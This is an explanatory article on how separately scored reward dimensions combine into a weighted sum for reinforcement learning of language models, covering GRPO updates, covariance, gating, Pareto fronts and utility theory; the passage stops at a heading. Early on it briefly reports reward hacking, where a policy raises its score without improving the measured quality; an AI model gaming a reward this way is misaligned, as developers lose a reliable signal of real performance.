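# Dependencies between rewards: why separately scored qualities can mislead when added into one training objective

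## What reward dimensions are and how they become one signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language and image models that can already produce fluent text or plausible pictures, to push the outputs toward qualities such as correctness, a fixed layout, brevity or safety. Each separately scored quality is a reward dimension, or "reward" for short. Training requires one number per output, so developers usually multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add up the results. This weighted sum does not account for how the rewards affect each other. Raising one reward may lower another, two rewards may measure the same thing under different names, and one quality may be useless without another. Even when two rewards are correlated across a model's outputs, though, a plain sum can still be exactly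 what the developer wants.

### Policies, rewards and where the scores come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks "on" or "off" at each temperature. It starts out random and shifts through trial and error toward the choices that earned reward. For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, and the whole reply usually counts as one action. The policy is the model itself, which gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The same prompt can produce different replies, some more often than others, and training shifts probability among them.

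A rule-based reward comes from a program that checks the output. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used two to train its reasoning model. The accuracy reward compares a maths answer with the known result or runs code against test cases, and the format reward checks that the reasoning sits between designated tags. A reward model is a second neural network that learns from examples of good and bad outputs to score new ones. DeepSeek-AI trained one for safety on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

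Earlier work on language models commonly used a single overall score from human preferences. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued that such a score carries little information about a long answer. Their example is a model's reply to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence falsely claims that boiling takes longer there, and the second correctly states that water boils there at a lower temperature. An overall reward of −0.35 does not show what was wrong. Separate rewards give the first sentence +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the second +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole reply +0.3 for completeness, so the penalty applies to the false sentence. Wu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more on particular kinds of error than on which of two answers was better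 overall. Changing the weights on the three rewards produced models that behaved differently.

More rewards are not always better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that models trained with only an accuracy reward and a well-designed prompt still learned the desired format quickly, so a format reward is sometimes unnecessary. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the target language, saw performance drop slightly, and kept the reward because the text became easier to read. Measuring the rewards could not have settled that choice, because it depended on what the model was for.

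### The weighted sum

With K rewards, r1 to rK, and a weight for each, the combined score of one output is

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

The weights determine how much a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a correct answer scores 1.0 and good formatting adds 0.1, so the possible totals are 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, and every correct answer outranks every wrong one. DeepSeek-AI gave accuracy and format the same weight. If both checks are scored 0 or 1, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format get the same total.

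In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code using the sum of seven rewards: 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without an error, 0.60 for passing all tests, up to 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution, and up to 0.20 for speed. A program that runs but fails a test can score at most 0.70, while one that passes every test scores at least 0.95. Calculating such totals before training shows which outputs a set of weights will reward more, but not whether the sum fits the goal.

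### One GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for turning such totals into changes in the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a separate network to estimate how well an output should be expected to score. GRPO drops that network and compares outputs with each other. When there are several rewards, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *GDPO*, the usual practice is to add them first and then apply GRPO to the total. One update goes like this:

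1. Sample a group of outputs from the policy for one prompt. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question.
2. Score each output on every reward.
3. Multiply by the weights and add, which gives each output its total R.
4. Subtract the group's mean total.
5. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread. The result is the output's advantage: how much better or worse it scored than its comparison set.
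6. Raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower that of outputs with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

The advantage of output i is (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R). Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all totals in a group are identical. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

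For example, a policy produces four outputs for the prompt "How many minutes are there in three and a half days?" and two rewards score each output. The correctness reward has a weight of 1 and gives a score of 1 for the answer 5,040. The brevity reward has a weight of 0.5 and gives a score of 1 for a reply under fifty words.

| Output | Correctness | Brevity | Total R | R minus mean | Advantage |
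|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, long | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: right, long | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.22 |
| D: right, short | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +1.22 |

The mean total is 1.0. The squared distances from it add up to 0.5, and dividing by three (one less than the number of outputs) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.408. The update makes D more likely because it scored above the mean, and C less likely because it scored below. A and B are correct, but the update doesn't directly make them more or less likely because their totals equal the mean.

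Dividing by four instead of three would give advantages of ±1.41. Both conventions are used, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice among the things that affect the estimate. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) divide by one less than the number of outputs, as do all the calculations here.

Every token of an output, meaning every word or piece of a word, receives the same advantage. D's +1.22 strengthens the correct arithmetic and the short phrasing alike, and nothing in the number records how much of it came from which. (GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward within the group before adding.)

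### Variance, covariance, correlation and the Pareto front

The 0.167 in the example is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The correctness scores (1, 1, 0, 1) have a variance of 0.25, and the brevity scores (0, 0, 1, 1) have a variance of 0.33.

Covariance measures whether two rewards move together. For each output, we multiply its difference from the mean on correctness by its difference from the mean on brevity, then average these products in the same way as for the variance. Output C is 0.75 below the mean on correctness and 0.5 above it on brevity, so its product is −0.375. Over all four outputs, the covariance is −0.167. The size of the covariance depends on the scales of the rewards, so it is hard to interpret by itself. Correlation removes the scales by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, and it always lies between −1 and +1.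 Here it is −0.58. Rewards with a negative correlation across the model's outputs are called conflicting rewards. Overlapping rewards have a positive correlation because they share a cause, a condition or an error.

Covariance between rewards already affects the advantages GRPO computes. Hu and colleagues point out that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. In the example, after weighting, correctness contributes 0.25 and brevity 0.083. The covariance between them contributes a total of −0.167, because it is counted once for each order of the pair. These sum to the 0.167 in the denominator. If the covariance had been zero, the same half-point lead would have given an advantage of 0.87 instead of 1.22. The conflict between the rewards made the update larger without changing which output scored highest.

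Correctness and brevity can occur together despite their negative correlation, as they do in output D. Only D has both, so the joint success rate, the share of outputs that satisfy every required quality, is 25%, although 75% of the outputs are correct and 50% are brief. In the British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, one option dominates another if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes that no other dominates, so raising one reward means lowering another. D dominates the other three outputs, so it is the only one on the front. Without D, the front would consist of the long correct answers and the short wrong one, and a developer would have to choose between correctness and brevity.

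The same comparison works for whole models. Three of the coding models that Hu and colleagues trained form the front. The largest passed all tests on 24.12% of problems and beat the reference solution's speed in 51.42% of eligible cases. The middle one scored 14.47% and 60.00% on these measures, and the smallest scored 3.95% and 67.86%. None of them dominates another. The smallest model's place on the front is uncertain because only correct programs are eligible for the speed comparison, and 3.95% of the 228 test problems is only nine programs.

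### Three kinds of dependence

People use "dependent" for at least three different things, and a developer who confuses them will reach for the wrong repair.

Statistical dependence means that rewards vary together across the sampled outputs. In many cities, flats near the centre tend to be smaller, so size and centrality are negatively correlated across the listings. A tenant who would pay the same for an extra square metre anywhere can still score each flat separately for size and location and add the scores, because the correlation describes the flats on the market rather than the tenant's preferences.

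Structural dependence means that one reward can be earned only if another has been earned, just as some places require learner drivers to pass a theory test before they can take the practical one. In the code rewards of Hu and colleagues, a program must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass the tests. In other cases, the developer creates the dependence with a gated reward, which drops to zero unless another reward passes a threshold. Olaleye and colleagues set their format, length and structure rewards to zero whenever accuracy was not positive, and note that the rewards then rose and fell together largely because of this rule. In the worked example, if brevity counts only for correct answers, output C loses its brevity point and the correlation between the two rewards goes from −0.58 to +0.33, although the outputs themselves are unchanged.

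Value interaction means that the value of having more of one quality depends on how much of another is present. For example, a left shoe is of little use without the right one. The two always come together in a shoe shop but may turn up independently in a lost-property box, so their correlation differs between the two places even though the value of a pair is the same. Sampling outputs therefore cannot reveal a value interaction; someone has to state a preference. According to PSI's *Interacting criteria*, a page from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, methods that quantify such interactions usually require the decision maker to do this. The literature sometimes conflates correlation with value interaction. The abstract of Marichal and Roubens's *Dependence between criteria and multiple criteria decision aid*, for instance, uses the phrase "interactive (correlated) criteria" as though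 the two words were interchangeable.

The remedies differ too, and a statistical dependence may need none. Olaleye and colleagues state that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant for the raw rewards. The example supports this. The average total of 1.0 is the average correctness of 0.75 plus half the average brevity of 0.5, and it would stay at 1.0 if someone shuffled the brevity scores among the four outputs. Correction may be needed when the developer means the weights to apply to something else, such as the part of each reward that the others do not already capture.

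With a structural dependence, the model often can't reach the later reward. Putting more weight on passing the tests doesn't help a model whose programs never compile, because every output in the group scores zero on the tests. Credit for the earlier steps does help, which is why Hu and colleagues give small rewards for syntax and compilation. A value interaction needs a different rule for combining the rewards, because a sum rewards each shoe separately whatever the weights.

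## Deciding whether the qualities can be added

A developer who adds rewards with fixed weights treats a point of brevity as worth the same in a wrong answer as in a correct one. This is sometimes right, and the developer can check before training by working out what the outputs will be used for.

### What the average total leaves out

Training on a weighted sum tries to raise the average total over everything the policy produces. If E[...] stands for that average, with likelier outputs counting for more, then

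E[w1 r1 + w2 r2] = w1 E[r1] + w2 E[r2]

The average total reward across outputs equals the average of r1 plus the average of r2, a rule called linearity of expectation. This holds whether the rewards rise together, conflict or are unrelated, because the average doesn't depend on their covariance. The covariance does affect the size of GRPO's updates.

So correlation cannot by itself make the average total wrong. For the same reason, the average total cannot show whether two qualities turn up in the same outputs. Suppose a policy meets each of two yes/no qualities 70% of the time. With weights of 1, the average total is 1.4. Adding 70% and 70% counts the outputs with both qualities twice, so the share with at least one is 140% minus the share with both. No share can exceed 100%, so at least 40% of the outputs have both. At most 70% can, since only 70% have the first quality at all. Three policies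 with the same average total illustrate the range, in outputs per hundred:

| Policy | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Average total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.43 |
| Unrelated | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Bundled | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1.4 | +1 |

If two qualities are met at rates p and q, the rate at which both are met together lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. The lower bound falls quickly with more qualities. If five qualities are each met 90% of the time, all five may be met together as little as 50% of the time.

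Which policy is best depends on the job, even though the correlations are the same in all three of the following cases. Suppose the outputs are replies to customers, and the two qualities are that the reply is correct and that it is in a language the customer reads. A reply with only one of these is useless, so the bundled policy is best. Now suppose the qualities are that the reply settles a billing question and that it settles a delivery question, and each settled question saves one phone call. All three policies then save 140 calls per hundred replies, and the sum is exactly right. If the qualities are a working web link and a working phone number, and either is enough, the spread policy is best because every customer gets at least one.

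Besides creating ties, adding the scores can rank a useless policy above a useful one. A policy that is always correct but never in the customer's language has an average total of 1.0. One that gets both right 45% of the time and neither the rest of the time averages 0.9, although only this second policy helps anyone. Giving language enough weight to reverse this ranking puts a policy that always uses the right language but is never correct above both.

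None of this matters much when the policy can learn to produce an output with both qualities for every prompt. Such a policy has the highest average total under any positive weights, and its joint success rate is 100%. A sum misleads when the policy can't learn to do this, or when training stops well before it does.

### Additive independence

In the 1960s and 1970s, decision theorists working on multi-attribute utility theory found the exact condition under which qualities can be added. The theory covers choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes with several attributes. A policy is a lottery over outputs, so the theory applies directly.

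In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Peter Fishburn observed that many procedures for rating people and products rely on independence between the criteria, often without saying so. He defined independence in terms of indifference between particular pairs of gambles. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, reports that Keeney and Raiffa's later textbook calls attributes additive independent if preferences between lotteries depend only on the probability of each level of each attribute, and not on how the levels combine. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state that this condition holds if and only if a sum of separate functions, one per attribute, can represent the preferences.

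Their example is a person who values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy only at 2, wealthy only at 1, and neither at 0. If all four states are equally likely, the expected value is 2. If the person has an even chance of both or neither, it is 2.5. Both lotteries give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, yet the person prefers the second, so the attributes are not additively independent. Shoham changes the 5 to a 3, which makes them additively independent because health then adds 2 with or without wealth, and wealth adds 1 with or without health.

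This person always prefers health to sickness, whether rich or poor, and wealth to poverty, whether sick or well. This is called utility independence, and it is a weaker condition than the one required for adding scores. A developer who reasons that "shorter is always better, other things being equal" has established something like utility independence, but not yet that brevity can go into a sum.

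Two yes/no qualities, A and B, can be added exactly when you would be indifferent between a coin flip that gives an output with both qualities or neither and one that gives an output with only A or only B. If you prefer the first flip, you see the qualities as complements, like a left and a right shoe, and if you prefer the second, you see them as partial substitutes.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a version that also measures the size of the interaction. Put the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and ask what an outcome would be worth if it were best on one attribute and worst on the other. If the two answers add up to 1, the utility is a sum. If they do not, and each attribute is utility independent of the other, the utility needs an extra term in which the two are multiplied. On this scale, the person in the example values health alone at 0.4 and wealth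 alone at 0.2. The missing 0.4 belongs to having both:

u = 0.4 × health + 0.2 × wealth + 0.4 × health × wealth

Answers that add up to more than 1 make the last term negative, as with the web link and the phone number.

People without mathematical training can answer such questions. Keeney elicited a utility function from the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It covered the percentage of blood requests the hospital could not fill from stock and the percentage of blood that expired unused. He checked that her preferences met the independence conditions and judged the function a reasonably good representation of them. He also describes an earlier project in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land under different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a utility function with interaction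 terms for each pilot, then had the pilots choose between forty pairs of situations and compared their choices with those the function implied. A developer can test a set of weights in the same way, by writing down pairs of outputs, choosing between them by hand and checking whether the weighted sum is higher for the chosen output in each pair.

Keeney notes that the additive and multiplicative forms may be good approximations even when their assumptions do not hold exactly. For example, if "only correct" is worth 0.8 and "only brief" is worth 0.15, the interaction is 0.05, which is too small to justify a more complicated rule in most projects.

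A weighted sum of raw scores also assumes that each additional point on a score is worth the same amount, which additive independence does not require. In Fishburn's result, the function for each attribute can have any shape, while a fixed weight makes it a straight line. For example, cutting a hundred words from a 150-word reply is rarely worth the same as cutting a hundred from a 3,000-word one. Transforming the length score before adding it fixes this and keeps the sum. Yes/no rewards do not have this problem because they take only two values, and a straight line can always pass through two points.

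### Fixed weights and dents in the Pareto front

A common objection to weighted sums is that some answers on the Pareto front cannot win under any choice of weights. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question about a medicine, scored for precision and readability. The dense answer scores (1, 0), the chatty answer (0, 1) and the middling answer (0.4, 0.4). No answer dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Their weighted totals are w1, w2 and 0.4(w1 + w2). The larger of two weights is at least half their sum, so either the dense or the chatty answer beats the middling one for any non-negative weights that are not both zero. Ranking the answers by their lower score instead gives 0, 0 and 0.4, which puts the middling answer first.

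On a graph with one reward on each axis, all points with the same total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the total means moving this line outward, keeping its slope fixed, until it reaches the last available point. The middling answer lies below the line that joins the other two, so it is never the last point reached, whatever the weights. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have had the highest total under equal weights.

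Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to language model training in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They state that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts (fronts with dents) and propose weights that change during training. The proof is sound for a set of points with dents, but a policy's average rewards do not form such a set when its outputs can be freely mixed.

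Any two policies, P and Q, can be combined into a third that tosses a biased coin before each reply, following P with probability λ and Q otherwise. By linearity of expectation, the third policy's average on every reward is λ times P's average plus (1 − λ) times Q's, so varying λ from 0 to 1 traces the whole straight segment between the two. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, because it contains the segment between any two of its points. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, which Lu and colleagues themselves cite, every point on the Pareto front of a convex set has non-negative weights under which no other point has a higher weighted total, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

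Different mixtures of answers can tie for the highest total. Giving the dense and chatty answers equally often produces average scores of (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, this mixture ties for the highest total with every other mixture of the two, including one that never gives the chatty answer. A penalty for drifting from a reference model, such as the one in GRPO, can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the mixture the developer wanted.

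The front can have dents when mixing is unavailable. A company may face one if it must choose one of three finished models and cannot route different prompts to different models. So may someone training a network too small to imitate both P and Q, or a policy that must always give the same answer to the same prompt. Lu and colleagues attribute dents instead to the highly non-linear relation between a model's parameters and its average rewards, but a curved relation does not imply a dented front. For example, if a single parameter θ sets the probability of the dense answer at 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the model otherwise gives the chatty answer, the averages are a curved function of θ but still lie on a straight segment. In a large network, such curvature can leave training stuck at a poor policy, and changing the weights during training may well help with this search problem. Lu and colleagues also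 found that their models learned some objectives sooner than others, so training with fixed weights kept working on rewards that had stopped improving. Their better results with changing weights are thus compatible with a front that has no dents.

### The value of each output or the value of the averages

The even mixture of dense and chatty answers scores higher than the middling answer on both averages, 0.5 to 0.4. But every patient gets an answer that is either unreadable or too vague. Whether the mixture is an improvement depends on what the developer values.

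Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish two calculations in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The expected scalarised return is the average of the outputs' values, each computed from that output's rewards. The scalarised expected return is the value computed from the average of each reward. If value means the lower of the two scores, the mixture has a value of 0 by the first calculation and 0.5 by the second, while the middling answer has 0.4 by both. The middling answer therefore ranks higher by the first calculation and lower by the second. The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum, because expectation is linear, so a developer who has only used sums may not have noticed the choice.

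For the medical question, it is right to average the value of each output, because one patient's readable answer doesn't help another patient. For a monthly computing budget, however, only the average length of replies matters, because short replies to some prompts can offset long replies to others.

The joint success rate is the share of outputs that succeed on both qualities, and it can't be calculated from the two separate success rates alone. Multiplying the two 70% rates gives 49% for all three policies in the earlier table, but this is correct only for the policy whose two qualities are unrelated. A developer who tracked each reward separately during training would see the same two curves for all three policies.

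When two qualities interact within each output, the developer can still give each output a single score by using the lower of the two rewards, their product, or a gated reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that this slows learning when a task takes many steps and its value depends on whether a running total clears a threshold. The value is unknown until the end, so the system gets one late reward instead of frequent feedback. This is a bigger problem for agents that carry out long tasks than for a model whose whole reply already gets one score.

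### The dispute over scalar reward

A broader debate in reinforcement learning is whether one number, a scalar, can ever be an adequate goal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, motor control and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk, and they preferred general methods for scalar reward to specialised methods for multiple objectives.

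Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a vector, which lists one number per objective, is more general than a scalar, because a scalar is a vector of length one. Collapsing the list into a single number loses information. They also pointed to the dents in the Pareto front, and added that a scalar cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outranks every possible gain on the second.

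The objection about dents applies to linear weights, but a scalar reward can also be nonlinear, such as the lower of two scores. The lexicographic objection is stronger, though it depends on whether single outputs or policies are being ranked. Suppose safety is scored 0 or 1 and brevity anywhere from 0 to 1. Adding twice the safety score to the brevity score ranks single outputs in lexicographic order, but it can fail to do so for policies. If one policy is 99.9% safe with an average brevity of 0, and another is 99.8% safe with an average brevity of 1, the second policy gets a much higher total. Reversing that order would take a safety weight above 1,000. A smaller gap in safety would need a larger weight, and no finite weight is enough for every gap.

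Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out what a goal must be like for a scalar to express it. The hypothesis in their title is the claim by Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, that maximizing an expected sum of scalar rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything a system observes and does. Four conditions, taken from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, are necessary and sufficient for some scalar function whose average reproduces the preferences:

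- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third distribution into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A fifth condition concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. It allows the scalar to be expressed as a reward at each step that depends only on the latest experience. The first four conditions are enough when there is one score for the whole reply.

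A lexicographic preference between policies breaks continuity, and Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can break independence. The two rewards in their counterexample can be read as usefulness and room left under a length budget. A long reply scores (1, −1) and a terse one (0, +1). The goal is the highest average usefulness with an average budget score of at least zero. A policy that gives long and terse replies equally often averages (0.5, 0), which is better than always replying at length because the latter breaks the budget. If half of each policy's replies are replaced with terse ones, the mixed policy drops to (0.25, 0.5) and the always-long policy moves to (0.5, 0). The second is now within the budget and more useful, so the preference has flipped although both policies underwent the same change. No score attached to single outputs can reproduce that flip, whether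 it is a sum, a product or a minimum. Weights of 1 and 0.5 come closest, but they give every mixture of long and terse replies the same total of 0.5, so the best policy within the budget only ties with the one that always replies at length.

Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. They note that vector rewards can express more preferences than scalar ones, but that the extra preferences violate at least one condition. Someone on Silver's side could take this as evidence that those preferences are irrational. That conclusion seems hasty for a spending limit, since a sensible company may well limit its average spending. Resolving the dispute would still leave most of the question open for someone combining rewards, because preferences can meet all the conditions for a scalar and still fail additive independence, as those of the person who wanted both health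 and wealth do.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that goals can change, which is a problem even when a weighted sum fits the current goal perfectly. They imagine a self-driving car trained on a fixed combination of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. When fuel prices jump, the developer must rewrite the reward and retrain the car, whereas a system that had learned about each objective separately could switch to a more economical policy immediately. Such systems generally take more computation to train, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede. A developer who trains on the total can still get a small part of the benefit by storing each reward separately, then ranking old outputs under new weights without scoring them again.

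## Measuring how the rewards depend on each other

Measuring how the rewards vary together shows how often the qualities occur in the same output and helps predict the size of the training updates. It cannot settle whether adding the rewards fits the goal.

### The procedure

1. Take a fixed set of training prompts and sample several outputs for each from the current model. Use the same length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how varied the outputs are) as in training.
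2. Store every reward for every output separately, before applying the weights. For a gated reward, store the value before the gate as well.
3. Compute the within-prompt correlation: subtract from each score the average for its prompt, then correlate what is left.
4. Compute the pooled correlation from the original scores of all the outputs together.
5. Count how many outputs show each combination of qualities, including the one with all of them.
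6. Repeat with fresh outputs on the same prompts as training goes on.

Separate rewards are easy to lose by accident. Olaleye and colleagues warn against wrapping all the reward functions in one function that returns their weighted sum, because the training software then receives only a single reward. GRPO and GDPO then run the same calculation, so comparing them is meaningless. They recommend checking that the stored rewards have one column per reward. They also suggest logging rewards for a few dozen steps before the main run, although they had not tested this advice.

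### Within a prompt and across prompts

Suppose a model produces two outputs for each of two prompts, and each output is scored on two rewards. The outputs score (1, 2) and (2, 1) on the first prompt, and (5, 6) and (6, 5) on the second. Within each prompt, the output that scores higher on one reward scores lower on the other, so the correlation is −1. When we pool the four outputs, both rewards average 3.5. Multiplying each output's two differences from that average gives 3.75 every time, or 15 in total, and the squared differences for each reward add up to 17. The pooled correlation is therefore 15/17, or about +0.88.

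The pooled figure is positive because the second prompt is easier on both rewards. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, and we divide by the number of outputs rather than one less, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompts' averages

Here, 3.75 = −0.25 + 4. Something similar can easily happen with correctness and brevity. Easy questions tend to get short, correct answers and hard questions long, wrong ones, which makes the pooled correlation positive. On any single question, the longer attempts may still be the correct ones.

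GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, so its denominator contains the within-prompt covariance. Within-prompt correlations also matter for GDPO. Liu and colleagues rescale the summed advantages across the whole batch at the end, but by then each reward averages zero on every prompt, so the differences in average reward between prompts are gone. The pooled correlation matters when a method normalizes each reward over the whole batch, as Olaleye and colleagues' WAS-PO does. They acknowledge that their correlation figures are pooled and do not describe the within-prompt correlations that matter for GDPO.

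With equal weights, both outputs total 3 on the first prompt and 11 on the second. GRPO normalizes within each prompt, so it gives every output an advantage of zero. Normalizing over the batch gives both outputs on the second prompt a positive advantage and both on the first a negative one, even though neither prompt has a better output to learn from. When every output to a prompt gets the same advantage, the effect cancels out on average over many samples, because a model cannot make all its replies to one prompt more likely at once, but it still adds noise to a single update.

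The pooled figures are still useful outside training. Customers send both easy and hard prompts, so the joint success rate they experience is pooled across both.

### Correlation created by a gate

If a developer pays a yes/no format reward only to correct answers, the reward will correlate with correctness however the model formats its wrong answers. Let pa be the average correctness reward and pf the average format reward after gating. An output can earn the format reward only if it is correct, so the share of outputs with both rewards is simply pf. The covariance of two yes/no rewards is the share with both minus the product of their averages:

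covariance = pf − pa × pf = pf(1 − pa)

A yes/no reward with average p has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula that Olaleye and colleagues prove:

ρ = √[ pf(1 − pa) / (pa(1 − pf)) ]

With pa = 0.6 and pf = 0.5, this is √(0.20/0.30), or 0.82.

Out of a hundred such outputs, 50 are correct and well formatted, 10 are correct but badly formatted, and 40 are wrong. The gate gives all 40 wrong answers zero, whatever their format. If 33 of them are well formatted, correctness and format are almost uncorrelated before gating. If all 40 are well formatted, the correlation before gating is −0.27. After gating, it is 0.82 in both cases, so only the ungated scores show how the model's formatting relates to its accuracy.

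The formula never gives a negative number, and it gives 1 when every correct answer is also well formatted. A correlation close to 1 may therefore mean only that the model has learned the format.

Gates also make graded rewards correlate with each other. In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, where the model had to write a call to an outside function, the length reward was zero for any output that failed the accuracy gate and between 0.61 and about 0.76 for any that passed. Most of its variation therefore came from whether the output passed the gate. The format reward had the same gate, and its correlation with the length reward averaged 0.80 over training.

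The same formula applies wherever one yes/no reward can be earned only if another is, even if nobody designed a gate between them. Hu and colleagues derive it for programs, which can pass their tests only if they run without an error.

### Drift during training

The correlation between two rewards depends on the current policy, so it changes as the policy learns. Hu and colleagues trained a coding model on two equally weighted rewards, one for running without an error and one for passing all tests. After about 100 steps, the share of programs that ran had levelled off at 0.92 to 0.96, while the share that passed kept rising, from about 0.36 to 0.54. The correlation between the rewards also rose, even though neither the rewards nor the value of a working program had changed.

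The formula explains why the correlation rises. If 94% of programs run, the correlation is 0.19 when 36% pass and 0.27 when 54% do. These values are rough because the researchers computed correlations within each group, while these success rates are averages over many groups. The rise also depends on the share of programs that run staying level. If that share had gone from 92% to 96% over the same period, the formula would give 0.22 at both the start and the end.

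Two training methods can move the correlation between the same two rewards in opposite directions. Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on school maths problems with a correctness reward and a gated format reward. At step 10, the correlation calculated from the formula was about 0.96 under GDPO and 0.98 under WAS-PO. By step 50, every correct answer under GDPO was also well formatted, which makes the correlation 1. Under WAS-PO, which corrects for correlation, the model meanwhile learned to leave out the required format, and the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50 and 0.19 by step 500. A correlation measured before training would have been badly out of date for most of the WAS-PO run.

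Averaging over successive batches makes a correlation estimate less noisy but slower to reflect changes. In the same work, each new batch counted for 1% of the running estimate. An estimate that started at 0.98 would still be about 0.60 at step 50, even if every later batch had a correlation of zero. A developer who wants to know the correlation at step 50 should draw new samples from the model at that step.

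### Small groups and constant rewards

A correlation computed from two outputs is always −1 or +1, unless one of the rewards is constant, so the −1 within each prompt in the first example is not by itself evidence that the rewards depend on each other. With four outputs and two yes/no rewards, the correlation can take only seven values: −1, −0.58, −0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.58 and 1. Hu and colleagues used groups of four for tool calling and eight for coding. A correlation from a single group of either size is too noisy to interpret, so the developer needs to combine many prompts, as in step 3 of the procedure.

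For rewards that follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a correlation ρ from N independent outputs is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√N. With 32 outputs, the batch size Olaleye and colleagues used, and no true correlation, that is 0.18, so chance alone could easily produce estimates as far out as −0.35 or +0.35. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 400 outputs. Even 400 may be too few, because the variance of the estimate can be several times larger for yes/no rewards that the model nearly always or nearly never earns. Outputs for the same prompt also resemble each other, which can divide the effective sample size by as much as the group size. In the worst case, 32 outputs in groups of four provide only as much information as eight independent outputs. Dividing the sample by prompt, repeatedly resampling whole prompts with replacement, and recomputing the correlation each time is a practical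 way to get a realistic margin of error.

If all the outputs in a group get the same score on a reward, that reward's standard deviation is zero and its correlation with any other reward is undefined. This happens often. A yes/no reward that each output earns with probability p is constant across a group of n with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.94 and n = 8, that is 61% of groups, and the share is higher if some prompts are easier than others and p still averages 0.94. Averaging the correlation over the remaining groups tends to leave out the easiest and hardest prompts, so the result may not hold for them.

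When a reward is constant, its correlation with any other reward is undefined, so software has to substitute a number. Hu and colleagues enter zero for every correlation that involves the constant reward. Olaleye and colleagues treat all the rewards as uncorrelated whenever any of them is constant over the batch. Both choices make a reward that never varies look like one that varies independently. In an early maths run, Olaleye's team mistakenly applied a check for JSON, a data format used in tool calls, to ordinary maths answers. Every answer failed it, and the recorded correlation was zero at every step. Reporting the correlation alongside the share of groups in which each reward is constant would expose such a mistake.

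### What correlation misses

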